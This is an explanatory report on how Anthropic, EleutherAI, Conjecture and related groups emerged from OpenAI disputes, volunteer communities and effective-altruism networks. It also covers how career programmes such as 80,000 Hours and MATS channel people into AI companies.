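Hagey traces the personal conflict to a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where the Amodeis lived with Holden Karnofsky, then Daniela's fiancé. Brockman argued there in early 2016 that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Dario thought the government should hear first. The three men were arguing about whom to tell, not how fast to build. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* starts its timeline with this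 dispute and reads too much into it by presenting it as a conflict between safety and caution on one side and growth and aggressive development on the other.

Dario joined OpenAI by the middle of that year. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing what every employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Dario thought the firings were needlessly cruel. One of the people fired went on to co-found Anthropic.

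That autumn an adviser Dario had hired proposed that OpenAI coordinate AI companies and governments. Brockman thought OpenAI could build on the proposal to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Dario asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, reasoning that selling to all of them would avoid upsetting the world order. Dario thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

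The worst fights were about the language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario, then research director, refused to let him. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Dario then told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. This mortified Radford, but Altman and Brockman gave in.

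Dario also felt he got too little credit. He was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Dario would become vice-president of research and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario was to stop disparaging projects that colleagues wanted to pursue but he didn't believe in.

A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. By March 2020 relations were so tense that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing, and Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Late that year Altman went to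 Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

These quarrels help explain why the break came when it did and why Altman couldn't mend it. They don't explain well why so many colleagues left, since most of them presumably had no stake in who met Obama. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, so her report draws on a wider range of sources than the others. But few people witnessed the scenes in offices and conference rooms, and by the time she wrote, the two companies were racing to go public. In The Decoder's reading, her report also contains plenty of evidence for the safety explanation.

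The three explanations fit together fairly well. People who expect AGI to be dangerous will care a great deal about who controls the research that might lead to it, so an argument over Brockman's place on the language project could have been about both power and safety. It is harder to know whether different management would have kept the group at OpenAI. In Hagey's account of Dario's last conversation with Altman, Dario's terms concerned whom he would report to and work with, and she mentions no demand for slower research or stronger safeguards. He may have made such demands elsewhere, or thought that reporting to the board was the way to get those changes.

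### Seven founders and a larger group

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders", seven in all. Hagey counts the siblings and "nearly a dozen other employees" who left OpenAI, but her figure includes people who left at about the same time without becoming founders. Some writers use "founder" loosely. Matuschak, for instance, names Catherine Olsson among the OpenAI employees behind the company, but she is not one of the seven.

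The investment site InterCapital gives the siblings' last job titles at OpenAI, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* lists the founders' positions when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Post at Anthropic in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | President |
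| Tom Brown | Engineer and first-named author of the GPT-3 paper | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Head of public benefit |
| Jared Kaplan | Physicist who worked with OpenAI on scaling laws | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher who led the scaling-laws study with Kaplan | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Head of research on interpreting models' internals | Interpretability research lead |

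Scaling laws describe how a language model's performance improves fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. They gave OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on larger models. The people who left citing safety concerns had done much of the work that made those models possible. Hao points out that scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback all began at OpenAI as safety projects and later brought it commercial success. Many safety-minded staff felt that Altman had taken their work and used it against its purpose.

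### The founders' ties to EA

Dario Amodei was interested in effective giving before effective altruism had a name. Daniela has said that in about 2007 or 2008 he was a fan of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. When Dario and Kaplan were both doctoral students, they shared a car to an academic fellowship event and, according to KQED, spent the drive discussing the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". Kaplan told the story in 2025 and joked about how much "largesse" two students had to give away. It shows an early shared interest in EA's central question, but it isn't evidence that Kaplan ever joined the movement.

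Written records confirm Dario's involvement. In June 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009*, explaining how he had chosen a charity. He was a graduate student in physics at Princeton and had discussed the decision with GiveWell's staff in several long conversations. He was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which means he joined in the group's first year. GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation that December with Amodei, Paul Christiano and six other people. By 2017, Amodei and Christiano were both advising Open Philanthropy.

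Dario signed a pledge, the strictest test of membership, so he counts as an early member of the movement. But he signed it about a decade before he left OpenAI, when Giving What We Can was concerned with poverty, so it doesn't show what he thought about AI in 2020.

Daniela's closest tie to effective altruism is her marriage to Karnofsky. Their 2017 wedding page said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th person to sign the pledge and had been married to William MacAskill. The movement's biggest donors were among Anthropic's first investors.

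OpenAI's leaders also had ties to EA. Brockman became interested in some of its ideas through Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2017 under the grant from Open Philanthropy. Less than four years later, several of the company's most safety-minded leaders had left. According to Hao, OpenAI soon refilled its safety staff with recruits from the AI safety community, while others from that community went to Anthropic. So people with much the same beliefs disagreed about which company to join.

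Effective altruism brought some of the founders together and connected them with people who already took AI risk seriously and were willing to work for them. None of these accounts describes an EA organisation planning the departure.

### Keeping a distance from the movement

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, didn't identify with "that terminology", and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

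Only Daniela can say how she identifies now, and people do leave movements. Her other two remarks are harder to accept. She is married to a founder of two of effective altruism's best-known institutions, and had described herself in its terms eight years earlier. The movement was also still using the name, and had surveyed its members under it the year before.

Askell's remark holds only to a degree. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but far less so than actual EA organisations, which seems about right. The links continued later in 2025, when Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

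The distance between Anthropic and EA is understandable. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and EA quickly became unfashionable in the technology industry. Hao writes that many people dropped the label while the movement's networks and values persisted. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists, so it is misleading to treat the company and the movement as one. The Anthropic employee added that anyone would struggle to look good when a journalist was looking for their most damaging quotes, and some people in EA thought it was unfair to cite a wedding page.

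The critics' main complaint was about candour. They asked why people should trust the company's leaders on matters outsiders can't check if those leaders are evasive about public information. Daniela could have said more plainly that she no longer considered herself part of the movement, and that it had shaped many of the people who built the company.

### The bet on frontier models

Anthropic's founders believed that safety research requires frontier models. Large models do things that small ones can't, so a method that controls a small model may fail on a large one. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the most capable models by training them, modifying them and examining their internals. Compute is expensive, so a safety group that wants its own frontier model has to attract investors and, before long, customers.

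Kaplan's version of the argument draws on his fifteen years as a theoretical physicist. He has said, admitting he was oversimplifying, that they taught him "theorists have no clue what's going on" without some outside source of truth. In AI, that source is the model itself. Shane Legg had made a similar case at DeepMind in 2011, when no such system existed. Ten years later, Anthropic's founders could cite GPT-3, which some of them had built.

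Greater capability was part of Anthropic's plan from the beginning. When the company announced its first $124 million of funding in May 2021, it said its goal was to do research that would make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable", and then to deploy them.

The argument suits people who want to build large models, and it has weak points. A lot of safety research may work nearly as well on models a generation behind the frontier, or on models that someone else has trained, which the open research groups had organised to provide. Anthropic could also speed up the race that Legg had warned about, and its safety research would then have to make up for the lost time. Anthropic replies that a successful and careful company can start a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety. That gives it another reason to seek commercial success, because rivals are unlikely to copy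 a company that fails.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how the bet looked to a junior employee. Vendrov joined in October 2022, hoping to help set the strategy for beneficial uses of the models. Within weeks he found that the company had mostly settled on "boring use cases" such as automating customer support. The revenue would help it raise more money for bigger models and more research. He also doubted that training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless would keep working as models grew more powerful. But he found his colleagues brilliant and could not win the arguments.

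### From forty people to more than five thousand

Vendrov remembers an office of about forty people on two floors of a building in San Francisco's financial district. At lunch one day, somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was really cool. There was an awkward pause, and the conversation moved on. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov was recalling this more than three years later, and he warns that he saw only a small part of the company. Still, the lunch conversation suggests that fear of AI was the expected reason for working there, and that even then a few people had other reasons.

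Fortune put the headcount at 2,500 in June 2026, and Nolan gives a figure of more than 5,000 for November. If both numbers are right, about half the staff joined in those five months, though the June figure may already have been out of date. Even if all forty of Vendrov's first colleagues had stayed, they would now make up less than 1% of the company.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are too few to represent a staff of thousands, and people who leave a company are often less happy with it than those who stay. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. But Dario Amodei seems to share some of the worry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he has questioned whether newer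 employees are joining for the right reasons.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei said that he spent a third, perhaps 40%, of his time on making sure the company's culture was good. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post description of his methods: essays, long memos on the company's chat system, and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". One investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A culture that depends this much on one man's talks and memos may be hard to keep up without him, and staff may find it awkward to disagree with him.

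Anthropic also tries to select for commitment. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The answer Anthropic wants is easy to guess. For the early staff, any payoff from the shares was distant and uncertain. By the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion, so an employee who sincerely gave that answer would have much more to lose.

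## How did a volunteer chat server give rise to AI companies?

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Unlike OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left, it had no salaries, investors or access to Microsoft's computers. Its volunteers wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, and within two years they had released four smaller language models. Two of the three founders later started Conjecture, a for-profit company for AI safety research, and other members set up their own research groups. In early 2023 the people who stayed turned EleutherAI into a nonprofit institute.

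### From a dormitory room to a Discord server

In 2019, Connor Leahy was a student and set up a system in his dormitory room to train a model like GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was withholding at the time. Google gave him free use of its AI chips, called TPUs, through its TPU Research Cloud, and he still had access when OpenAI announced GPT-3 the next year.

The fullest account of what happened next is a history, full of memes and in-jokes, that EleutherAI (2021) wrote for its first anniversary. On another programmer's Discord server, Leahy brought up a paper that made training a much larger model look almost possible. He suggested trying it, apparently as a joke, and another member replied "this but unironically". The few people who took up the idea soon filled the server's channels with it, so on 7 July Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own server. They first called it LibreAI,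 then EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. By their own account, they didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

Some people joined because OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3. One of them, Shivanshu Purohit, wrote that he had never focused on AI safety before, and that friends from the server helped him find his first stable job. Less than three years after joining, he was one of the institute's three leaders.

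### Free labour and borrowed chips

Anyone could join the server and become a member of EleutherAI by saying they were one. Nobody received a salary. Phang and colleagues describe a typical project. Someone read a new paper, thought of a question and ran a few small experiments alone. If the results looked promising, they recruited volunteers from the discussion channels and asked for a share of the group's donated compute. The project might then get a public channel, where visitors could read updates and offer help.

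Almost all of this happened in writing, so a newcomer could search months of earlier discussion before contributing. Phang and colleagues say they saw people with little background in computer science become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. This is an anecdote from enthusiasts, and they don't say how many newcomers gave up.

The volunteers could supply labour but not chips, so at first they used Google's TPUs, which then required a programming library that they hated. On 2 January 2021 they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out graphics chips (GPUs) for machine learning. Stella Biderman, who later became the institute's executive director, explained on the server that CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", publish the model's weights, and distil the model,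 which means training a smaller one that imitates it and costs less to run. No money would change hands, and the volunteers had planned to publish and distil the model anyway.

The deal made commercial sense for CoreWeave because anyone who downloads a large model needs powerful chips to run it, and CoreWeave had chips to rent. Biderman also told members that the company was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft was a much larger cloud provider and OpenAI's main backer, so CoreWeave had good reason to want a free alternative to OpenAI's models.

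EleutherAI still depended on what its donors could spare. By mid-2021 it had code that could train a model as large as GPT-3, but CoreWeave's hardware wasn't ready because of a worldwide GPU shortage. The volunteers used their spare TPUs to train a smaller model while they waited. They never released a model as large as GPT-3.

### The Pile and four language models

A language model learns from text, and OpenAI had neither released GPT-3's training data nor described it in much detail. The volunteers looked at Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and found the average page very poor. They spent months assembling a better collection, the Pile, which held 825 gigabytes of text. They published a paper about it on New Year's Day 2021.

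They then trained four models, two of them under the name GPT-Neo.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's size | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 0.7% and 1.5% | Google's TPUs |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% | Google's TPUs |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11.4% | CoreWeave's GPUs |

The volunteers saw the GPT-Neo models as practice for something far bigger and left them on their hard drives for months. When they released the models, the response surprised them. Wired wrote about the models, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its interface.

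According to Phang and colleagues, each release was the largest public English-language model of its type at the time. They leave out an earlier 11-billion-parameter model from another group because it did worse than much smaller ones. Leaving it out seems fair, but it also shows that parameter count is a rough guide to what a model can do.

### The safety argument for release

EleutherAI's members said safety was a primary reason for building the models. They thought people understood large language models very poorly, and that companies couldn't be the only ones examining them, because companies had "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing".

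The argument works quite well for the models they released. A spammer who wanted GPT-J's abilities in June 2021 could already get something similar from OpenAI. The volunteers' original plan would have been harder to defend, because it meant giving away a model as capable as the best one OpenAI sold. A chip shortage may have kept them from having to decide whether to release such a model.

Another objection is that while a finished model mostly helps people who want to use or study it, the Pile dataset and the training software also helped people build their own models. Some of those people would be safety researchers, and others would be competitors in the race that many in AI safety wanted to slow down.

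The early record does not show whether the benefits outweighed this. In its first year, EleutherAI released a huge dataset and three models, and its first contribution to the wider alignment community was a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The benefits therefore had to come mainly from what other people did with the models. EleutherAI now reports more than 100 million downloads and over 200 papers from its own research. The papers are better evidence of benefit, because a download could be for safety research or for writing advertisements.

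The volunteers knew they might be helping to build something dangerous. One of them compared the field to a Manhattan Project run by "random nobodies from the internet" and likely to ignite the atmosphere. Shane Legg had been aware of much the same risk when he founded DeepMind.

### The groups that left

In a second retrospective, from early 2023, EleutherAI reported that its members had written 28 papers in eighteen months. It also listed three groups that had left to start their own organisations. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, Louis Castricato started CarperAI, and Tanishq Abraham started MedARC, which applied large language models and similar tools to medicine.

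CarperAI, one of the groups that came out of the server, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback and wanted to make this kind of training freely available. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Leahy, the chief executive of another group from the server, distrusted the method and thought it hid the problem. He compared it to putting a smiling mask on something alien, with the mask staying on only until a user pushes the model too far.

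It is hard to say exactly when CarperAI left EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues, who included Castricato, had described it in 2022 as a lab within EleutherAI. EleutherAI had no payroll or membership list, so a group could drift away while its members kept talking in the same channels. Other projects left more gradually. Volunteers trying to reproduce AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, attracted so many biologists and chemists that they moved to a separate server, which grew into the OpenBioML community.

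Few of these groups were companies in the usual sense. Conjecture was a for-profit business with venture capital, but EleutherAI described CarperAI as a lab and MedARC as an organisation. Many of the smaller offshoots were communities built around a single project. The server produced far more researchers than businesses, and many of its core members took jobs elsewhere.

### Stability AI and its open partners

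Stability AI, the company that released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, was one of EleutherAI's sponsors. It also drew heavily on open research. Stable Diffusion was trained on image collections assembled by LAION, a separate volunteer group that had published two very large datasets and supported DALL-E Mini, a popular free image generator. EleutherAI's members had been generating images with AI since 2021, when a bot in one of their channels produced more than 35,000 images on spare GPUs. EleutherAI lists Stable Diffusion among the projects that people from its community helped start or contributed to.

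The open groups produced data and techniques that Stability AI could use in a product, and they trained people to work with them. In return, the groups got chips and money that no university was likely to give a group of strangers on the internet.

The risk for them was that a young company could support them only while it had money. In March 2024 Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive after reports that the company was running short of money. EleutherAI was less exposed than a group with a single donor, because it had at least five other donors when it became an institute. It has continued since, with a somewhat smaller staff.

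### Conjecture's plan to pay for alignment research

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture in London with Gabriel Alfour in late 2021 or early 2022, depending on the account. The company announced itself on 8 April 2022. Its founders and early staff were mostly former members of EleutherAI, according to a profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism.

Conjecture also had ties to effective altruism. It recruited heavily from the movement and raised $10 million from venture investors, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series by two anonymous writers, one of them a technical safety researcher. The investors included Sam Bankman-Fried and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, who also gave money to EleutherAI. Anthropic's first funding round had been about twelve times as large.

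The founders considered other structures before choosing a for-profit company with products to sell. Conjecture (2022) explained that this structure would let it raise money quickly while keeping as much freedom as possible to expand its alignment research. If many investors were interested, it could also pick the ones who supported its mission.

Readers of the announcement questioned this plan. Conjecture replied that separate teams would build the products on its internal tools, so the work would take little of its researchers' time. It thought it could make money without advancing the frontier, because the field was moving so fast that keeping up would be enough. It also said it would change its strategy if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered it $200 million a year for alignment research, though such an offer was unlikely given what EA donors were then spending on AI safety as a whole.

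The reply shows that the founders saw the for-profit form as a way to get money, and would have given up the plan to fund themselves by selling products if philanthropists had given enough money. It does not address what they would have done if the products had started to sell and the research had not gone well.

Conjecture was also more secretive than EleutherAI, where discussions had been public by default. It kept its research private by default, and staff reviewed each piece before publication for "infohazards", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. When the announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the founders had changed their minds since EleutherAI. The reply was that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything.

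The company was more open about itself than about its research. Its founders published a retrospective after only eight months, and the company published a survey of its staff on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction. According to the Alignment Forum, its research began with three subjects: new ways of thinking about large language models, methods for interpreting their internals at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

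### From cognitive emulation to a product

By 2023 Conjecture had settled on an idea it called cognitive emulation. The company defined this as an AI architecture that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways people can understand and control, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) explains the reasoning behind it. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI developers "grow" a program from a mass of data and can't read the result. In most fields, people have to understand something better before they can make it more powerful. AI developers can make a model more capable just by adding data and chips, so its abilities outpace anyone's understanding of it.

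They compare this with a former employee's account of Oracle's database, which consisted of millions of lines of tangled code. After every small change, programmers had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then fix thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour think AI development is worse, because Oracle's engineers could at least test each part of the code separately. Nobody can do that with a neural network, and fixing one fault often causes another that nobody predicted.

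They wanted developers to treat AI as software that people design, test and maintain. They had in mind tasks that an employer could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. Conjecture used this idea to build Tactics, a tool for programming with AI models. The company promised customers automations in which they could review every step, and offered to build custom systems for large companies.

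The diagnosis is persuasive, but that doesn't mean customers would pay for the solution. A deliberately limited system has to compete with systems that have no such limits, and a business that only wants its invoices processed may choose whichever works best at the time. The promise of reliability would appeal most to banks, hospitals and other buyers for whom one bad error is very expensive. In December 2024, Conjecture was still showing people how to use Tactics to build a text game and a copy of a popular web game, and was advertising for partners to develop the product.

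### Leahy turns to campaigning

While he ran Conjecture, Leahy increasingly argued that technical work alone would not be enough. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and warned that the future would belong to machines if people built systems more capable than themselves and failed to control them. He also worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies governments, and accused the big AI companies of trying to escape regulation.

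In March 2026 Leahy, who had earlier tried to give everyone a copy of GPT-3, announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. ControlAI explains in *Superintelligent AI* that it wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

These positions are less contradictory than they seem. GPT-3 was nowhere near superintelligent, and someone can reasonably want the public to study weak models while opposing anyone building overwhelmingly strong ones. Leahy was worried about AI throughout, but his idea of how to reduce the danger changed from open research to a company and then to legislation. The company he founded lasted about four years, and his next job was at an organisation that doesn't sell anything.

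### A research institute with open doors

By early 2023, EleutherAI's remaining organisers had reached the limits of what volunteers could do. They wrote in the second retrospective that their biggest obstacle was time, because most people can't do advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. They formed a nonprofit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors were soon working on research full time. Biderman ran the institute with Purohit and Curtis Huebner. Leahy gave up his leadership role but joined the board, so for a time he helped oversee an open laboratory while running a company that kept its research private by default.

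The institute described its income as charitable donations and grants. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* named the donors as Friedman and five companies, most of which made their money from AI: Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, and the design-software company Canva.

EleutherAI had argued that for-profit companies have reasons to play down the risks of their technology. A sceptic could apply the same reasoning to an institute that depends on donations from such companies. The open server is a real safeguard, since a sponsor would find it hard to suppress an awkward result when anyone can read the discussion and download the data. It does less to limit donors' influence over which projects happen at all, because a project that needs a thousand GPUs can't go ahead if no donor will lend them. The GPU shortage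 of 2021 had already shown how far a donor could determine what EleutherAI built, even when both sides had the best intentions.

The institute makes the standard tool for testing open models and has founded a coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh to improve how the field measures AI. Hugging Face also hosts many of the models that researchers test. There is no sign that this connection has biased the results, but people who rely on them should know about it.

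The institute also stopped trying to release ever larger models. The volunteers had trained models because researchers had no other way to get them, but by 2023 other groups were publishing plenty. The Decoder reported a shift from developing models to interpreting and evaluating them. EleutherAI still did some training, and that year it released Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from different stages of training and a record of the order of each model's training data. Researchers could use these to study when a model develops a particular ability or fault, which is hard to do with only the finished model.

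EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, along with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. *Building the Global Research Community* reports that EleutherAI has passed on more than $1 million to community projects. The institute also lends compute to young research groups that want to set their own agendas. Its server is still open to anyone, but it now asks people who come to learn about AI research mainly to watch. Those who want to take part can apply to a five-week online summer programme, where experienced researchers supervise participants.

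## How do people move from these communities into AI companies today?

EleutherAI's first volunteers learned AI research by joining a chat server and helping out. People who worry about AI now have a more organised route. They can get free career advice, win a place on a paid fellowship and live on a grant while they do research, then apply to an AI company or to a nonprofit that tests its models. Senior staff of EA organisations sometimes move straight to a company. A few nonprofits have also produced companies.

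### Career advice from 80,000 Hours

The EA careers charity 80,000 Hours has published a guide to jobs at AI companies since June 2023. An early version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, said that many roles had high potential to reduce risks. It also described the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage.

The charity decided to revise the guide in May 2024. 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these companies. By then OpenAI's board had tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman, and several senior safety staff had resigned. The revised guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), changed "many roles" to "some roles" and gave "it's complicated" as its overall recommendation. The charity now thought that hoping to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't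 be a big reason to join.

The revised advice depends mostly on the job. 80,000 Hours recommends safety research, information security, some governance work, and jobs designing the rules for releasing models safely. It advises against most other jobs, from building larger models to sales and personnel, unless readers trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. It also warns that some companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. It says anyone who joins should keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit.

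The jobs that the charity advises against make up a growing share of openings at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

Critics also asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board altogether. The charity kept some listings and linked them to its guide. It reasoned that even a reckless company would want to stop its models leaking to competitors, so people working on security there could still do good. Another critic thought the advice had given the most ethically motivated people permission to join companies when they might otherwise have taken university jobs at university pay, and that this had weakened independent criticism of the industry. That objection is harder for the charity to answer, because its guide helps individuals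 compare jobs and can't show what happens when hundreds of people make the same choice.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI. In July 2026, its job board also stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager explained in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that AI had progressed faster that year than he expected and that he now saw an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board still lists junior jobs in those fields, partly because he hopes people will learn skills there and later use them on AI.

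He also reported that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. This is weak evidence of what people in EA want, since anyone put off by the first change had probably stopped visiting.

### Fellowships and what happens to the fellows

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, is one of the main ways people move from reading about AI risk to working on it. In summer 2026, its fellows worked for twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Each received $15,000, housing, meals and a $12,000 compute budget. Their mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and government institutes, so a fellow could spend the summer working for a possible employer.

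About 2,200 people applied for that cohort and roughly 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions. A language model rejected applicants who clearly fell below the minimum standard, and language models scored the written materials of the rest. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations.

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. One recruitment notice gave these figures beside a total of 446 fellows, as if they covered everyone. In a later notice, when the total had passed 500, MATS specified that they covered only alumni who had graduated before 2025. Neither notice separates safety jobs at companies such as Anthropic from those at universities or nonprofits.

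In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment: 49% had jobs or internships, and 29% were doing independent research, usually living on grants or savings. One person was working on making AI more capable. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 36%. The true share is probably much higher than that but below 78%, because alumni with good news to report are more likely to reply.

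The figure for capabilities work looks especially unreliable. In an online discussion, someone from the programme said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job, which would mean that about one in nine of these alumni worked on capabilities. The two figures may describe different groups of alumni, but the difference matters to anyone who worries that safety training supplies the companies' ordinary research teams.

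A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 respondents, but according to the analysis on the MATS admissions site, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part. Its figures for jobs at frontier companies are also hard to believe. In the newest cohort, which had 18 respondents, it reports 94% working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories. A job at Anthropic might count as both, but it is unlikely that nearly every respondent's job would. None of these surveys reliably measures the share of fellows who join frontier companies.

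In the same survey, 32 respondents credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore comes from people who know the fellow and can vouch for them.

Philanthropists fund most of this route. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and also makes large grants for training safety researchers. A newcomer may depend on its money for both career advice and a first job before joining an AI company.

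### From grantmaker to company

Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is the most prominent person to move from an EA organisation to an AI company. He first became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he wrote about the principles behind voluntary safety commitments. One such commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. Karnofsky now helps to design that policy at Anthropic, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, his affiliate profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

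Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 but did not announce it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the move for Fortune the next month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed the hire. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so the appointment gave the company another family tie. Karnofsky has since argued that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, and can try out policies that regulators could later require.

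Nothing suggests that Karnofsky was unqualified for the job. But he had led the biggest funder in AI safety, and people who relied on its judgement had good reason to want to know where he had gone. 80,000 Hours refers readers of its guide to his article about what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and discloses in a footnote that he co-founded its largest funder and that his wife owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

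Carlsmith was more open when he made the same move ten months later. He announced his departure in a long public essay, which he had first shown to the communications staff of both organisations.

### How a nonprofit produces a company

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it can't raise money by selling shares. Its managers can't give its software or research to a company they own, because a charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose. If they want investors, they can set up a separate company that pays the nonprofit for those assets in cash or shares. Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), lawyers at Morrison & Foerster, report growing interest in these spin-outs. In one deal their firm worked on, the nonprofit ACT sold to a new company and kept a minority interest.

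That new company was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers, also became a PBC when it left the nonprofit Ought in 2023. Ought wanted to use machine learning to support good human reasoning, and it had built Elicit partly to do its research. In an earlier Q&A, Ought explained that its method relied on reasoning steps that people endorse, so it needed users who cared about reasoning well and had hard problems to solve. A product also gave the team quicker feedback. Ought doubted it would have built one if it had been working on a more theoretical alignment problem.

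Ought made Elicit a separate company so that it could raise money and grow, according to Data Phoenix, and valued the stake it would keep. The venture capital firm Fifty Years led a $9 million investment in Elicit. Much of Ought's research had depended on the product, so that research presumably moved to the new company too. Ought's stake gave the charity a share of any profit, but Elicit's new investors also had a say in what it should build.

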